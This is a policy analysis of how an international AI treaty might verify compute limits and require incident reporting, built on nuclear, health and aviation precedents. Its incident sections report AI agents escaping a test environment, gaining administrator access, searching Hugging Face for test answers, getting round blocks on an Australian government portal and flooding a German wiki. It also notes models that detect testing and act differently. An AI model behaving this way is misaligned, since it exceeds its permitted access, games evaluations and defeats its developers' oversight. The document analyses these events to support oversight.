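A server can check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be less than about 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. The method does not show what the chip is doing.

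### What the chips are doing

A data centre can use the same chips to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions with a permitted one. With the methods of 2025, chips had to exchange far more data to train a model than to answer questions. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors could restrict the connections between chips at permitted sites.

Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic. In one test that Ansari describes, it was right 95 per cent of the time. Even at that accuracy, most of its alarms could be false if training jobs are rare. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs a month, 100 of them for AI training, and the software judges both kinds correctly 95 per cent of the time. It would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others, so about five out of six alarms would be false. A huge training run would stand out by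 its size, but nobody has systematically tested how well such software works when users try to disguise their work.

The chip could provide better evidence. The H100 already contains counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner could falsify the record. Some engineers propose adding a second processor in a sealed enclosure to count the operations. It would erase its secret keys if anyone opened the enclosure. Ansari found no working prototype in the work he reviewed. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the feature. Even if companies started now, inspectors could not rely on it widely until about 2032 to 2034.

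Ansari argues that these devices should work like the IAEA's seals, which show if someone has tampered with them. The devices would not have to be unbreakable. A government with an advanced laboratory might be able to alter a few chips, but altering thousands would be slow and expensive. Tampering at the factory is a greater danger because it could affect a whole production run.

Another method would let inspectors check a training run after it had finished. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals and a record of the data used between them. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, repeat the training from the copy at the start of each, and see whether the result matches the copy at the end. Checking only some intervals is like testing a few cans of plutonium instead of all of them. Researchers have not yet proved that a dishonest developer could not fool the check.

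Ansari's main conclusion is that the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature. This is true of devices inside the chip, but not of physical inspection, which he rates as ready to use and well suited to a treaty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. An AI agency could do the same at the largest data centres while engineers developed less intrusive methods.

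### How long a forbidden run would take

Suppose a chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, about 40 per cent of the H100's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times Belfield's figure for OpenAI's GPT-4, would need:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds

With 100,000 chips, that would take about 145 days, so inspectors would have months to notice a very large building running at full power.

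Scher and colleagues want much lower limits:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody could give a model that predates the agreement more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.
- A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Smaller runs would need no approval.

The top limit is a twentieth of what GPT-4 used, so the agreement would forbid anyone to repeat that 2022 training run. The limit also has to work with the rule on unmonitored chips. At the speed assumed above, sixteen chips would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's top speed, and run at half of that speed. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. Their figure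 is the safer one for setting a rule, and it means that someone with sixteen chips could pass the top limit in two years without having to declare any of them.

The next table uses the slower speed and adds their estimates of how easily governments could find data centres of different sizes.

| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |
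| 1,000 | 29 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 9½ months | Starts to become difficult |
| 16 | 5 years | Difficult |

The largest sites are easy to find, but their owners could use them to break the limit in an afternoon. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of plutonium metal within a month, which would be far too slow for these sites. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors or instruments there all the time, and want owners to switch off any chips that nobody can monitor properly.

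A site with about 1,000 chips may be the hardest case, because it could finish a forbidden training run in a month and governments might not know that it existed. They could not detect it from its electricity use. BLOOM, an open model trained with about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, used an average of 150 kilowatts during training, roughly what one fast charger for electric cars delivers. To find such a site, governments would have to rely on sales records, smuggling investigations and, as with secret nuclear programmes, people who knew about it.

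### Why the limits wear out

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing. Anson Ho and other researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed falls to a third every year, and Scher and colleagues use this figure in their case for the draft agreement. Over three years the saving would be:

3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times

If efficiency improved sixfold a year instead of threefold, the computing needed to train a model would fall by a factor of 216 in three years, instead of 27. A model that now takes 100,000 chips 145 days to train would then take about 460 chips the same time, or about 3,700 at the slower rate. Governments could easily find a site with 100,000 chips but might miss either of the smaller ones.

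The effect on small clusters is just as serious. Sixteen unmonitored chips now need five years to match a 10²⁴ FLOP model. After three years of threefold yearly gains they would need 67 days, or just over eight days at the faster rate. To keep up with the threefold gain, governments would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. They would soon be monitoring home computers. Scher and colleagues consider that morally wrong and are unsure whether it is possible.

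These figures are averages, and progress can be much less steady. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, by itself cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. But some of the most important improvements have different effects in small and large training runs, so a small cluster may not get the full benefit of an average gain.

Governments also face pressure to raise their limits. The compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months, so more and more fairly ordinary models pass the EU's threshold, and some researchers want to raise it tenfold. A single limit cannot both identify the most advanced models and mark a level of danger for long, because it should rise over time for the first purpose and fall as methods improve for the second.

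A limit on new training also does little about existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these developers had published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nobody can take back a published file, so Scher and colleagues would let people keep using these models and forbid only large amounts of further training.

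Inspectors would also struggle to detect theft. When someone steals plutonium, the accounts no longer balance, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. The best hope of detecting the theft is that the owners might notice the transfer, since the largest models fill terabytes of storage.

Developers can improve a model after its main training run as well. Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute. For a model trained to the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, that is less than 10²² FLOP, which developers would not have to report. They can also let a finished model compute for longer before it answers, which often improves the result and requires no new training.

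Finally, a developer may not need one large data centre. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. Ansari notes that it is unclear whether this approach can keep up with the leading models, but if it can, large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade. A customer could also split work among several cloud companies, much as people split bank deposits to avoid reporting rules, and the companies would have to share records to notice.

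### Limits on research

Because better methods make any limit on compute less effective, Scher and colleagues also want to restrict the research that produces those methods. Counting chips would be less useful for enforcing this restriction. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the technical innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Eight H100s is half the size of the largest cluster that the agreement would leave unmonitored, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find all clusters this small.

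Developers who want to use a new method still have to test it on a larger scale, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in big ones. Inspectors could therefore review the code for training runs at monitored data centres and look for undeclared techniques. These reviews would stop people from applying the results of secret research on the largest clusters, though they would not uncover the research itself. Code review is probably the most practical of the 28 methods Scher lists, because the inspectors would already be at the site.

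Most of the other promising methods rely on people. Perhaps tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to improve the most advanced models. Inspectors could interview them and place auditors in their companies, and governments could reward those who report violations. The American financial regulator, the SEC, pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A good precedent for relying on insiders is Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed his country's secret biological weapons programme.

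Scher acknowledges that governments could use the power to watch researchers to suppress legitimate work or political opponents. Watching researchers would also become less effective if AI systems took over most AI research, which several companies are trying to achieve, because a secret project would then need chips but hardly any scientists who might talk. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and remains unsure how well governments could verify such restrictions.

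### What tests of a model can show

Inspectors could also examine the models themselves through evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. An evaluation can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but no current method can rule out that ability. A model that fails might succeed when someone else tries different instructions, better tools or a little more training.

The IAEA has a similar problem when it reports that it has found no sign of undeclared material. But inspection does not change how uranium behaves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent AI models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this.

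*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts inspecting AI with a missile check from the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union had banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, and any trained expert could confirm the reading. AI has no comparable measurement. Some researchers try to work out what a model is computing from its internal numbers, but their methods are not yet good enough to settle a dispute between governments.

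Evaluations could still help inspectors decide where to look. If a model were much more capable than expected from its declared training, the developer might have used more compute than declared or a forbidden method. Inspectors would have reason to ask further questions, as they would after finding a particle of highly enriched uranium at a plant declared to produce only low-enriched uranium. The evidence from the model would be weaker, though, because nobody can predict very well how capable a given amount of training should make a model.

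### The missing unit of danger

The IAEA can plan its work around 8 kilograms of plutonium because physics determines roughly how much material a bomb needs. AI inspectors have no agreed threshold, whether an amount of computing or a test score, above which a model might cause a catastrophe.

FLOP measure the computation used to train a model, and the same amount of computation yields more capable models over time, whereas 8 kilograms of plutonium will be as useful to a bomb-maker in 2040 as they are today. Two thefts of 4 kilograms of plutonium make one significant quantity, but two models trained with half the permitted compute do not simply combine into one trained with all of it. Specialists also disagree about which danger to measure. A model that is very good at breaking into computers may be little use to someone making a biological weapon.

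Horowitz and Kahn question whether AI has a natural threshold. A country's position changes as soon as it gets its first nuclear bomb, even a crude one, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. They acknowledge that superintelligence might be an exception.

Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They chose 10²⁴ FLOP as a cautious guess, slightly below what developers had used for models near the forefront in August 2025. They would prefer to limit abilities directly, but nobody can predict a model's abilities with confidence before it is trained, so a limit based on test scores would come too late, after the model existed. Perplexity, which OpenAI has suggested as part of a common measure, has the same drawback, and it measures how well a model predicts text rather than how dangerous it is.

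An imperfect number can still be useful. The significant quantity is approximate too. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, although a test of 151 kilotons would not have been much more dangerous. Governments mainly need a figure they can measure and are willing to accept.

An AI limit would need revision far more often than the limits in these examples. Under the draft agreement, the head of the technical staff could change the limit immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. If they disagreed, the old limit would apply, and it would become less meaningful every month.

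### Protecting trade secrets

An AI company's most valuable secrets include its models' weights and its training methods, which are also what inspectors would most like to see. Under the draft agreement, a developer that wanted approval for a medium-sized training run would have to show inspectors all its training code and data. Inspectors would read the material at the site or through a secure system that recorded who had looked at it, and could not take away any storage devices. These rules would make it hard to copy a large dataset, but they would not stop an expert from remembering an idea. Scher points out that many secrets about training methods are hard to protect because they are small pieces of knowledge.

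Software could reduce the number of people who see the code by checking all of it and reporting to inspectors only whether it found a violation. Both sides would have to trust that the software had checked the right code and that nobody had manipulated the result. Some chips also have a protected area that might one day be used to confirm a simple fact, such as that a run stayed below the limit, without revealing anything else. The H100 has such an area, but Ansari reports that the existing versions could not cover the many chips that work together in a large training run.

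Measurements from outside the computers reveal the least. Inspectors can count chips and record power, heat and network traffic without learning how a model works, but they also learn less about whether the owner is following the rules. Ansari considers this conflict between privacy and verification unavoidable. The most acceptable compromise is probably to use outside measurements at most sites and read code only when the measurements do not match the owner's declarations. Similarly, under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA usually needs a specific reason to ask for access to places outside nuclear sites.

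## Could AI accidents be reported as outbreaks and nuclear accidents are?

Governments could probably set up a reporting system for AI accidents sooner than an inspectorate, since they would not first have to agree how dangerous a model is or let foreign inspectors into data centres. But a deadline for reports would do little by itself, because in the two best-documented AI incidents of 2026 the developer took longer to notice what its systems had done than to tell anyone about it.

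### The treaties after Chernobyl

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear power station detected the fallout. Exactly five months after the explosion, the IAEA's members adopted two treaties, one on early notification and one on assistance. Negotiators drafted both in about four weeks that summer, helped by voluntary guidelines the agency had already published. The notification treaty could take effect quickly because it needed the consent of only three states. It did so on 27 October 1986, according to the IAEA's *Early Notification Convention*.

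The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and where. It must then promptly send what it knows about the cause, the amount released, the weather and the likely course of events, though it may give these details in confidence. Every member keeps a contact point open at all hours. The duty falls on the state even if a private company runs the plant.

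The treaty sets no reporting deadline in hours and no penalty, and the state where the accident happens judges whether the release matters to other countries. These weaknesses are tolerable in the nuclear field because other countries' instruments can detect a large release, as Sweden's did. But an AI system that breaks into a foreign computer may leave traces that only the victim or the developer can find.

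Under the assistance treaty, a country can ask for experts and equipment through the IAEA. Other governments decide what to offer, and the country that asked for help directs the work on its own territory.

### Safety standards and Fukushima

The IAEA's voluntary safety standards become binding when national regulators write them into laws and licences. The agency also sends teams, at a government's invitation, to compare a power station or a regulator with the standards. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety added peer review. Every three years, each member reports on how it keeps its civil nuclear power stations safe, and the other members question it at a meeting in Vienna. The treaty has no penalties, so the main pressure on members to comply is the risk of embarrassment.

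On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power station, which was protected only against waves of less than 6 metres. Three reactors melted down. Japan belonged to the Convention, and in 2007 an IAEA team had reviewed its nuclear regulator and advised Japan to clarify the regulator's role. But until after the accident, the regulator remained part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

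The review had found part of the problem four years before the accident, but nobody could make Japan act on it. Afterwards, Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, proposed that the agency review randomly chosen power stations, but governments kept the reviews voluntary. In 2015 they rejected a Swiss amendment that would have required safety improvements at older plants, and issued a declaration instead.

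AI standards could spread in the same way. An international body might publish rules for isolating a dangerous model during tests, and national regulators could make them compulsory. The result would still depend on the few governments that host the leading developers.

### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit security flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents escaped from the test environment and searched Hugging Face's systems for answers to the test.

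In a separate case in June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got around blocks on Australia's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that a government review later found the agent had not reached sensitive personal data.

The table shows how long the news took to travel in these and two other cases. Dashes mark unclear dates.

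| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent on the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by Australia's prime minister |
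| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | – | – | – | 4 September, by outside researchers |
| Anthropic's models in three organisations' systems | From April | – | – | 30 July, by Anthropic |

The International Health Regulations give a state up to 48 hours to assess an event and then 24 hours after that assessment to notify the WHO, so a government that learns of an outbreak late can still report it on time.

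Measured this way, OpenAI met the standard in the Hugging Face case. It received an alert on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the company immediately. But Hugging Face had already found the intrusion itself. It had published a warning and gone to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

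OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. According to OpenAI's August technical report, around 26 May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the same series of tests, but staff advised that the run did not have to stop. After agents overloaded a software service on 4 July, OpenAI took the service offline and found that the agents had gained administrator access. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

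If OpenAI had discovered the Medicare breach on 12 August, the IHR deadline for assessing and reporting it would have been 15 August. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency concerned 26 days after that deadline. It explained the gap as "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A rule that counted the reporting deadline from the end of an investigation, without limiting the investigation's length, would have excused the delay. The IHR avoid this by giving officials only 48 hours to assess an event.

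The breach took place 84 days before the email, and up to 55 of those days passed before OpenAI had a record of it. Even if OpenAI had reported perfectly after 12 August, Australia would have been uninformed for most of the northern summer. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that OpenAI found the breach only by looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Developers should therefore have a duty to monitor their agents as well as a duty to report.

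Australia was slow too. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, and they took about 36 hours to see it. They confirmed the security flaw on 15 September and told the country's cyber intelligence agency that evening. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, rightly complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". But an international rule would also need a national office that could recognise such a message and pass it on, which the IHR and the nuclear treaty both require.

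OpenAI had not publicly disclosed the wiki incident. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned site for German software developers. Other companies have had similar problems. Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems after a configuration error gave them internet access during tests. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months late.

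### What an AI alarm would need

Wei and Heim (2025) studied nine reporting systems in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* and identified seven choices that designers of such systems face, including who must report, whether reporters can stay anonymous and what happens after a report. Their definition of an incident includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, which are often the only early warning. The public AI Incident Database holds more than 2,000 reports of harm from systems already in use, but it leaves out near misses.

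Suppose a rule required developers to report whenever an AI system got past a control meant to contain it and reached the internet or someone else's computers. Under the IHR's time limits, OpenAI's first report would have been due around 29 May, six weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. If the rule also included AI systems that already had internet access, it would have covered the Medicare breach and Anthropic's cases. It might still miss the wiki incident, because anyone could post there. A third trigger, for agents that act on outside sites in ways their developer did not authorise, would cover that incident but produce many more reports.

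An early report might not have prevented the intrusion, since OpenAI's own staff saw warnings and let the tests go on, but it would have given someone outside the company a chance to question that decision. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The nuclear treaty makes only states responsible for reporting accidents, which would not be enough for AI. The Soviet state owned Chernobyl, but OpenAI is a private company, and the US government would learn of most accidents there only if OpenAI reported them. The company would have to tell its own government, which would then warn the international body and the affected countries. In case the government is slow to pass on the warning, the rule could also require the company to notify victims directly.

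The body would also need permission to act on unofficial reports, which the WHO has had since 2005. A victim was the first to disclose the Hugging Face break-in, outside researchers revealed the wiki posts, and instruments in Sweden detected the Chernobyl accident. Employees are another source of such reports. Under OpenAI's new procedure, any employee can flag an incident, but the company decides whether to publish it.

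Protecting people who report is harder, because some of these events may be crimes. Australia set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether OpenAI's agent had broken the law. A developer that expects prosecution has a reason to disclose less and to speak through lawyers. In American aviation, pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI rule could similarly reduce penalties for developers that report promptly, keep penalties for those that conceal events, and leave victims free to seek compensation.

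Finally, somebody has to judge the evidence. Two non-profit groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face case, but by agreement with OpenAI. The UN's scientific panel called the case "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI, but it cannot demand a company's records. An alarm body would need a small technical staff with a right to see logs after a serious incident, a much narrower power than inspecting data centres at any time.

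Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, thinks the UN could detect AI incidents and share information about them better than separate national systems could (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards that would start with cross-border incident reporting and comparable tests. The Finnish-Norwegian appeal also calls for governments to share reports of serious incidents.

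### Duties already in force

The European Union and California already require some reports. OpenAI has also published its own procedure, which is voluntary.

| Rule | What sets it off | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days after the developer becomes aware | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
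| The same code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same |
| California's law on frontier AI | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's emergency office, or an authority able to respond |
| OpenAI's framework | Behaviour that the company decides to disclose | 6 or 12 working days; none for complex cases | The public |

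The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets out how they can comply. But The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits none of the code's categories neatly. The rules may not cover unreleased models either. An internal prototype carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* casts doubt on whether Europe's reporting duty extends to it.

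California's law, which took effect in January 2026, counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, and none of the cases in the table did. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is open to dispute. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

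OpenAI announced its framework on 16 September, six days after emailing Australia. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks, of which only the two for simpler cases have target dates. The Hugging Face break-in would have gone on the slowest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the company promises an initial notice "as soon as possible" when a case affects outsiders. A full account of a complicated breach can reasonably take time, but the people affected need the first warning soonest in those cases, and they have no fixed deadline to rely on.

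### The American-Chinese channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of what they now call "super intelligence". The announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to tell the other. On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described it as a way to warn quickly of serious incidents, but the governments were still developing it (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026).

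Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country would probably trigger a notification. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such events, then agree when to notify each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects notification to require something more serious, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. None of the four cases in the table would clearly have met Chan's threshold.

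The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971, when each promised to tell the other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Such a warning can stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. AI accidents carry the same danger, since a country whose hospital computers fail because of an AI agent from abroad may suspect the foreign government. But these warnings work only if officials answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

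A bilateral channel also leaves out other countries. It would not have alerted Australia to the Medicare breach or Germany to the wiki. These countries would need a wider system, even if the United States and China shared the most sensitive warnings only with each other.

### Secrecy, false alarms and severity

Companies and governments have good reasons to keep some details secret. A report explaining how AI agents had broken into a system could help criminals do the same before anyone repaired the flaw. It could also reveal to a rival what an unreleased model can do. Triolo thinks how long the American-Chinese channel lasts will depend on how it protects such information.

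In computer security, people usually warn those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. OpenAI did this on 6 July, when it privately told the maker of the software its agents had exploited. An AI rule could likewise require a short confidential notice within days and a public account later. But organizations could use the confidentiality to avoid embarrassment. After the Medicare breach, the Australian agency's head of information security wanted OpenAI to promise not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A fixed date for publication, with extensions only while a flaw remains unfixed, would make that harder.

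False alarms are a bigger problem for AI than for reactors because agents do so many runs. If one run in a million looked suspicious, a billion runs would produce 1,000 cases, most of them probably harmless. An office that received them all might end up like the Australian inbox, where staff were used to hoaxes. A narrow trigger, such as actual access to an outsider's computers, would help. It would also help to keep reports separate from public alarms, because a false report takes up some of an analyst's time, while a false public alarm may make a company lose customers and the alarm body lose credibility. The WHO receives far more signals than it announces, and it has declared few emergencies.

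AI accidents also have no agreed severity scale. The Australian agency rated the Medicare breach "low" in impact. That was fair if the rating referred to the files, but an agent that gets around repeated refusals may be a serious warning even if it finds nothing valuable. A single scale would have to combine the harm done with what the event reveals about the system, and experts may disagree about how much weight to give each.

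Reporting can begin without a severity scale. The nuclear treaty took effect four years before the IAEA and its partners introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale, which runs from 0 to 7, in 1990. Even with the scale, first ratings have sometimes been wrong. Japan initially rated Fukushima at level 4 and raised it to 7 a month later. Under the IHR, officials answer a few yes-or-no questions about an outbreak instead of giving it a number. AI developers could similarly report within two days whether a system escaped a control, whether it reached someone else's computers, and whether it could do so again.

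## Would powerful states and companies submit to an AI agency?

Powerful states have accepted outside checks mainly when their rivals accepted the same checks, or when they would have lost trade by refusing. Neither condition holds for AI yet. The United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other of serious incidents, and the leading American companies have made promises to the White House that no court can enforce. Another way to apply pressure is used in aviation and banking, where an international body assesses national regulators and other countries limit business with countries whose regulators fail. So far this has worked much better on small countries than on large ones.

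### A danger most voters have not felt

AI has not caused a disaster like Hiroshima that would frighten governments into acting. An analysis in the magazine Foreign Affairs, summarised in Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, argues that the AI incidents of 2026 are unlikely to create lasting political pressure because they happened far from most people's daily lives and have not yet done large-scale damage. Politicians would therefore have to win support for controls on a danger that still seems abstract.

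Governments sometimes found agencies without a catastrophe. In 1944, 52 states signed the convention behind ICAO, the aviation agency, because they wanted aircraft to be able to cross borders. In 1989 the G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to fight money laundering, because they were worried about drug profits. Both bodies became stricter after later shocks. ICAO's safety audits became compulsory in 1999, after several deadly crashes, and the FATF added rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments could likewise set up a modest AI body now and strengthen it after an accident.

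### Private companies

The Foreign Affairs analysis also points out that governments built nuclear weapons under their own strict control, while private companies build most AI for profit. Horowitz and Kahn would rather regulate AI sector by sector than copy the nuclear regime. Sectoral rules suit a medical or financial product, but they would have done little about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face during an internal test.

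An AI agency would need the consent of states, and states can compel their companies, so private ownership is less of an obstacle than it seems. Chemical companies already admit international inspectors. Under the American law that put the chemical weapons treaty into effect, officials can seek a search warrant if a company refuses. The harder problem is that a government may not want to compel a company on which its economy or armed forces depend.

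The United States has so far relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Outside audits would get companies used to opening their records, and an international agency could later build on that experience. But the accord is voluntary, and a company can ignore an auditor's findings without breaking any law.

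### Military work

The leading states would almost certainly try to exempt their own military AI, just as the recognised nuclear powers exempted their weapons plants. The EU's AI Act already leaves out systems used only for military purposes.

Still, the strongest states have sometimes opened military sites to each other. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each government tolerated this because it got equal access in return, which the IAEA does not offer the nuclear powers.

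Talks on military AI have not got as far as inspection. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement included the agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's advice unless governments defined which decisions humans must make. A promise of human involvement would be very hard to verify, because an officer who approves every recommendation without thinking is still technically involved.

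A treaty might exempt military uses and limit the number of advanced chips each state can reserve for them. Inspectors with a register of all such chips could confirm that the rest stayed at civilian sites. But governments that fear each other would want large reserves, and a large reserve would be enough for a forbidden training run.

### Slow agencies and fast technology

The IAEA carried out its first inspection five years after its founding, whereas AI models change within months. Some agencies can update their standards without renegotiating a treaty each time technology changes. ICAO's 36-member Council adopts technical standards by a two-thirds vote, and the standards take effect unless a majority of member states object.

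Even a rule that hardly anyone opposes can be slow to take effect. Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014. ICAO adopted a standard in November 2015 that airlines should track their aircraft at least every 15 minutes over the oceans, but it didn't apply until November 2018. This delay supports Scher and colleagues' idea of letting technical staff change some limits at once.

Speed also affects how much warning inspectors can give. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, writes that a dangerous change in an AI project might take months but could conceivably take minutes. Inspectors could follow the ten largest data centres fairly easily, but they might not notice that a company had switched off a safety feature to speed up automated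 research. He suggests that trustworthy AI auditors might help, though nobody knows whether they could do the job.

Wasil offers a partial answer to the worry that any agreement will break down as governments change. An agreement would need to last only until researchers had learned how to control advanced AI, and it might be politically possible to give them 10, 30 or 50 years. But the agreement might collapse before they finished, and rivals could then race with better chips than they had at the start.

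### Penalties without a world police

Inspectors can establish facts without settling what to do about them. In Brundage's view, hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, but the country was still bombed.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can both veto penalties in the Security Council. Other governments can still restrict trade without the Council's permission.

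| Method | Who decides | What an offender loses | Who can probably escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral to the Security Council | Fifteen states, five with a veto | Potentially most of its foreign trade | Permanent members and their allies |
| Loss of market access | Each importing country or bloc | Customers | States strong enough to retaliate |
| Control of chip exports | The few countries that make chips or the machines for producing them | New computing power | Exporters and countries with their own chips |
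| Certification of countries | An agency, with members applying the penalties | Customers, chips or both | States too important to exclude |

Restricting market access puts strong pressure on a company, but less on a large state. In 2012 the EU began to charge foreign airlines for emissions on flights to and from Europe. China forbade its airlines to take part without permission, and the US Congress gave the government power to do the same. Within a year, the EU suspended the charge on most intercontinental flights. In 2016 ICAO's members agreed on a weaker worldwide scheme, probably in part because of the European pressure. A European rule on AI might follow the same course, especially since Trump threatened tariffs in 2025 against countries whose digital rules harm American companies.

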